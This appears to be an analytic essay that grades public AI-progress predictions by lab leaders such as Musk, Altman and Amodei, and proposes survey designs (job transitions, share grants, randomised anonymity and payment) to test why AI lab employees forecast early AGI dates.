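Named heads of AI companies have made public predictions, and some of the deadlines have passed. To keep the count fair, the same rules apply to everyone. A prediction counts only if it names an event and a deadline before October 2026. It is a hit or a miss according to the plain meaning of its words. If a company is the only judge of its own success, the result goes in a separate category. Most of the statements in the table come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

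| Who | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Miss |
| OpenAI | An "automated research intern" | September 2026 | Hit, by its own measure |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" | January 2029 | Open |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | Open |
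| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Superintelligence "in sight" | None | Cannot be graded |

Musk's first prediction was wrong because in April 2026 the best AI systems could reach 80 percent success only on fairly short software tasks, and skilled programmers reliably complete longer ones. Someone who counts breadth of knowledge as intelligence could disagree. Altman's "probably" will be hard to grade even after the deadline, because a forecaster who gives events a 60 percent chance should be wrong four times in ten.

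In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built its research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention, so a stricter judge might have decided that OpenAI missed its goal. A company can also move staff and computers to a goal it has announced. Meeting the deadline is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can carry out its plans than that it can predict AI progress in general.

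One miss and one self-graded hit are far too little evidence to estimate anyone's constant bias. The list also has a selection problem, because journalists repeat bold predictions more often than cautious ones. To build a useful record, someone would have to write down every dated statement when a lab leader makes it, along with the rule for judging it.

### From short questions to arrival dates

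A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how fast the forecaster thinks AI will improve on measurable tasks and how much improvement they think AGI requires. Short-term questions test only the first. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores mean, so they could forecast the same scores and still differ by decades on AGI.

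In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but a difference that size would occur by chance 39 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' surveys also suggest that forecasts of individual milestones are only weakly related to forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, while a new sample in 2019 expected it by 2034. The expected date for human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060.

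The 2022 tournament directly tested whether accurate short-term forecasters have distinctive views about the long term. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. However, a real connection would have been hard to detect with so few questions and so little variation in accuracy, since the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The estimates were also about catastrophes, not about when AGI will arrive.

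METR's pilot suggests which disagreements short-term evidence could settle. When experts and superforecasters assumed that AI had beaten people at month-long research projects, their forecasts of faster AI progress came close together. But they also disagreed about the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every such event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent, and even assuming a tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. The figures are rough because there were only 18 participants, but benchmark results are unlikely to resolve a disagreement like this.

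If lab employees' forecasts on a hundred benchmark questions turned out to be 20 percent too fast, a reader would have a good reason to correct their next benchmark forecast. To apply the same correction to their date for AGI, the reader would also have to assume that the employees make the same mistake about what AGI requires. They could be too optimistic about benchmark scores but right about what AGI requires.

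### Separating the stake from the knowledge

Lab employees differ from other people in what they know, what they stand to gain, and what they believed before they took the job. To find out which of these affects their forecasts, researchers need cases where one changes and the others do not. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a group that leans toward early dates.

| Comparison | Private information | Selection | Motivated belief | Strategic reporting |
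|---|---|---|---|---|
| After accepting a lab job, before starting | No change | No change | Moves earlier | Only public answers move |
| After a year in the job | Moves, in either direction | No change | Stays early | Only public answers stay early |
| After leaving and selling all shares | Stays, then fades as the knowledge ages | No change | Moves back later | Public answers move back |
| More shares, same job | No difference | No difference if the company fixes the grant | Larger lean | Larger lean in public answers |
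| Questions on which the lab gains nothing | Lean wherever staff know more | Lean stays if they are enthusiasts in general | Lean disappears | Lean disappears |
| Random anonymity | No difference | No difference | No difference | Smaller lean |
| Random payment for accuracy | No difference | No difference | Little difference | Smaller lean |

The weeks between accepting a job at an AI lab and starting it are especially useful. A new recruit already has a salary and perhaps shares to look forward to, but has not yet seen any unreleased models. If recruits' forecast dates for AGI move earlier in those weeks by more than other people's do, what they have learned inside the lab cannot be the reason. Some people accept the offer just after something has convinced them that AGI is near, which could also explain the shift, so the survey needs several answers from before the offer. People who applied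 and did not get the job would make a good comparison group.

Departures are harder to interpret because someone who leaves over disappointing progress will forecast later dates than before, whatever happens to their shares. Layoffs and team closures are better cases, since the person did not choose them. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab researchers only once each, so the interviews show their views after leaving but not how those views changed.

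Researchers could track job changes in a panel such as LEAP at little extra cost, because Murphy and colleagues already know where each member works. But the panel would need many more members. Researchers would have to observe about 88 people changing jobs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. LEAP began with 76 people from the whole AI industry.

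Comparing colleagues who own different amounts of the company avoids some of these difficulties. Two engineers on the same team see the same models and hear the same arguments. There should also be enough disagreement to study, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. It is better to compare people in the same role whose grants differ because they joined before or after the share price rose than to compare everyone who has many shares with everyone who has few. Senior staff usually have more of both shares and information, and people who expect AGI soon may ask for shares instead of salary. A sale in which employees can turn shares into cash allows another test, because it immediately reduces their financial stake without giving them new information about AI.

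Lab employees can be compared with other experts on questions where the lab has more or less to gain, without any change in anyone's circumstances. LEAP already includes both kinds of question. Its members have forecast the value of top AI companies per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. They have also forecast the share of recruits at large technology companies with a year's experience or less, where a lab gains little either way. Suppose lab employees are 0.4 standard deviations above other experts on questions with a commercial stake and 0.3 above them on questions without one. Then most of the difference is general enthusiasm, and only 0.1 can be attributed to the stake.

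The most useful questions would be those on which enthusiasm about AI and a forecaster's own interests lead to opposite forecasts. For example, a lab gains if freely available models stay far behind its own, but someone who simply expects all AI to improve quickly should expect those models to catch up. If lab employees forecast fast progress for their own products and slow progress for free competitors, enthusiasm alone would not explain it. They might still know something about how hard their methods are to copy, but such forecasts can usually be checked within a year or two.

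Randomly assigning anonymity would separate what people believe from what they are willing to say. Researchers would tell half of the lab employees in a survey that their names and employers will be published next to their forecasts, and tell the other half that neither will be. If the named half gives earlier dates, the cause is either strategic reporting or an employer who punishes only one kind of error. Asking for the full range of probabilities could help to reveal the second cause.

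Payment is the hardest of these designs to apply to AGI. At a 4 percent annual return, $100 paid for accuracy in 25 years is worth less than $40 today, and someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may not care about the money at all. Payments can work for questions that close within a year. The 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy, and so does LEAP, but rewarding every participant leaves no unpaid group for comparison. LEAP's payments for predicting the panel's later verdict reward honesty about AI only indirectly.

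Economists have used random assignment to study wishful forecasts in the laboratory, as Mayraz did with his farmers and bakers, and the American settlement with investment banks changed real analysts' incentives. LEAP, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey have apparently published no results from such comparisons among AI developers. The yearly survey would be a convenient place to start. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collects forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and AI's effect on researchers' productivity, and most of the answers will be known within months of the end of the year. Its organisers could ask respondents for their employer and a rough figure for their shares, then randomly choose whose names to publish. They would need about 176 lab employees in each half to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on a single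 question.
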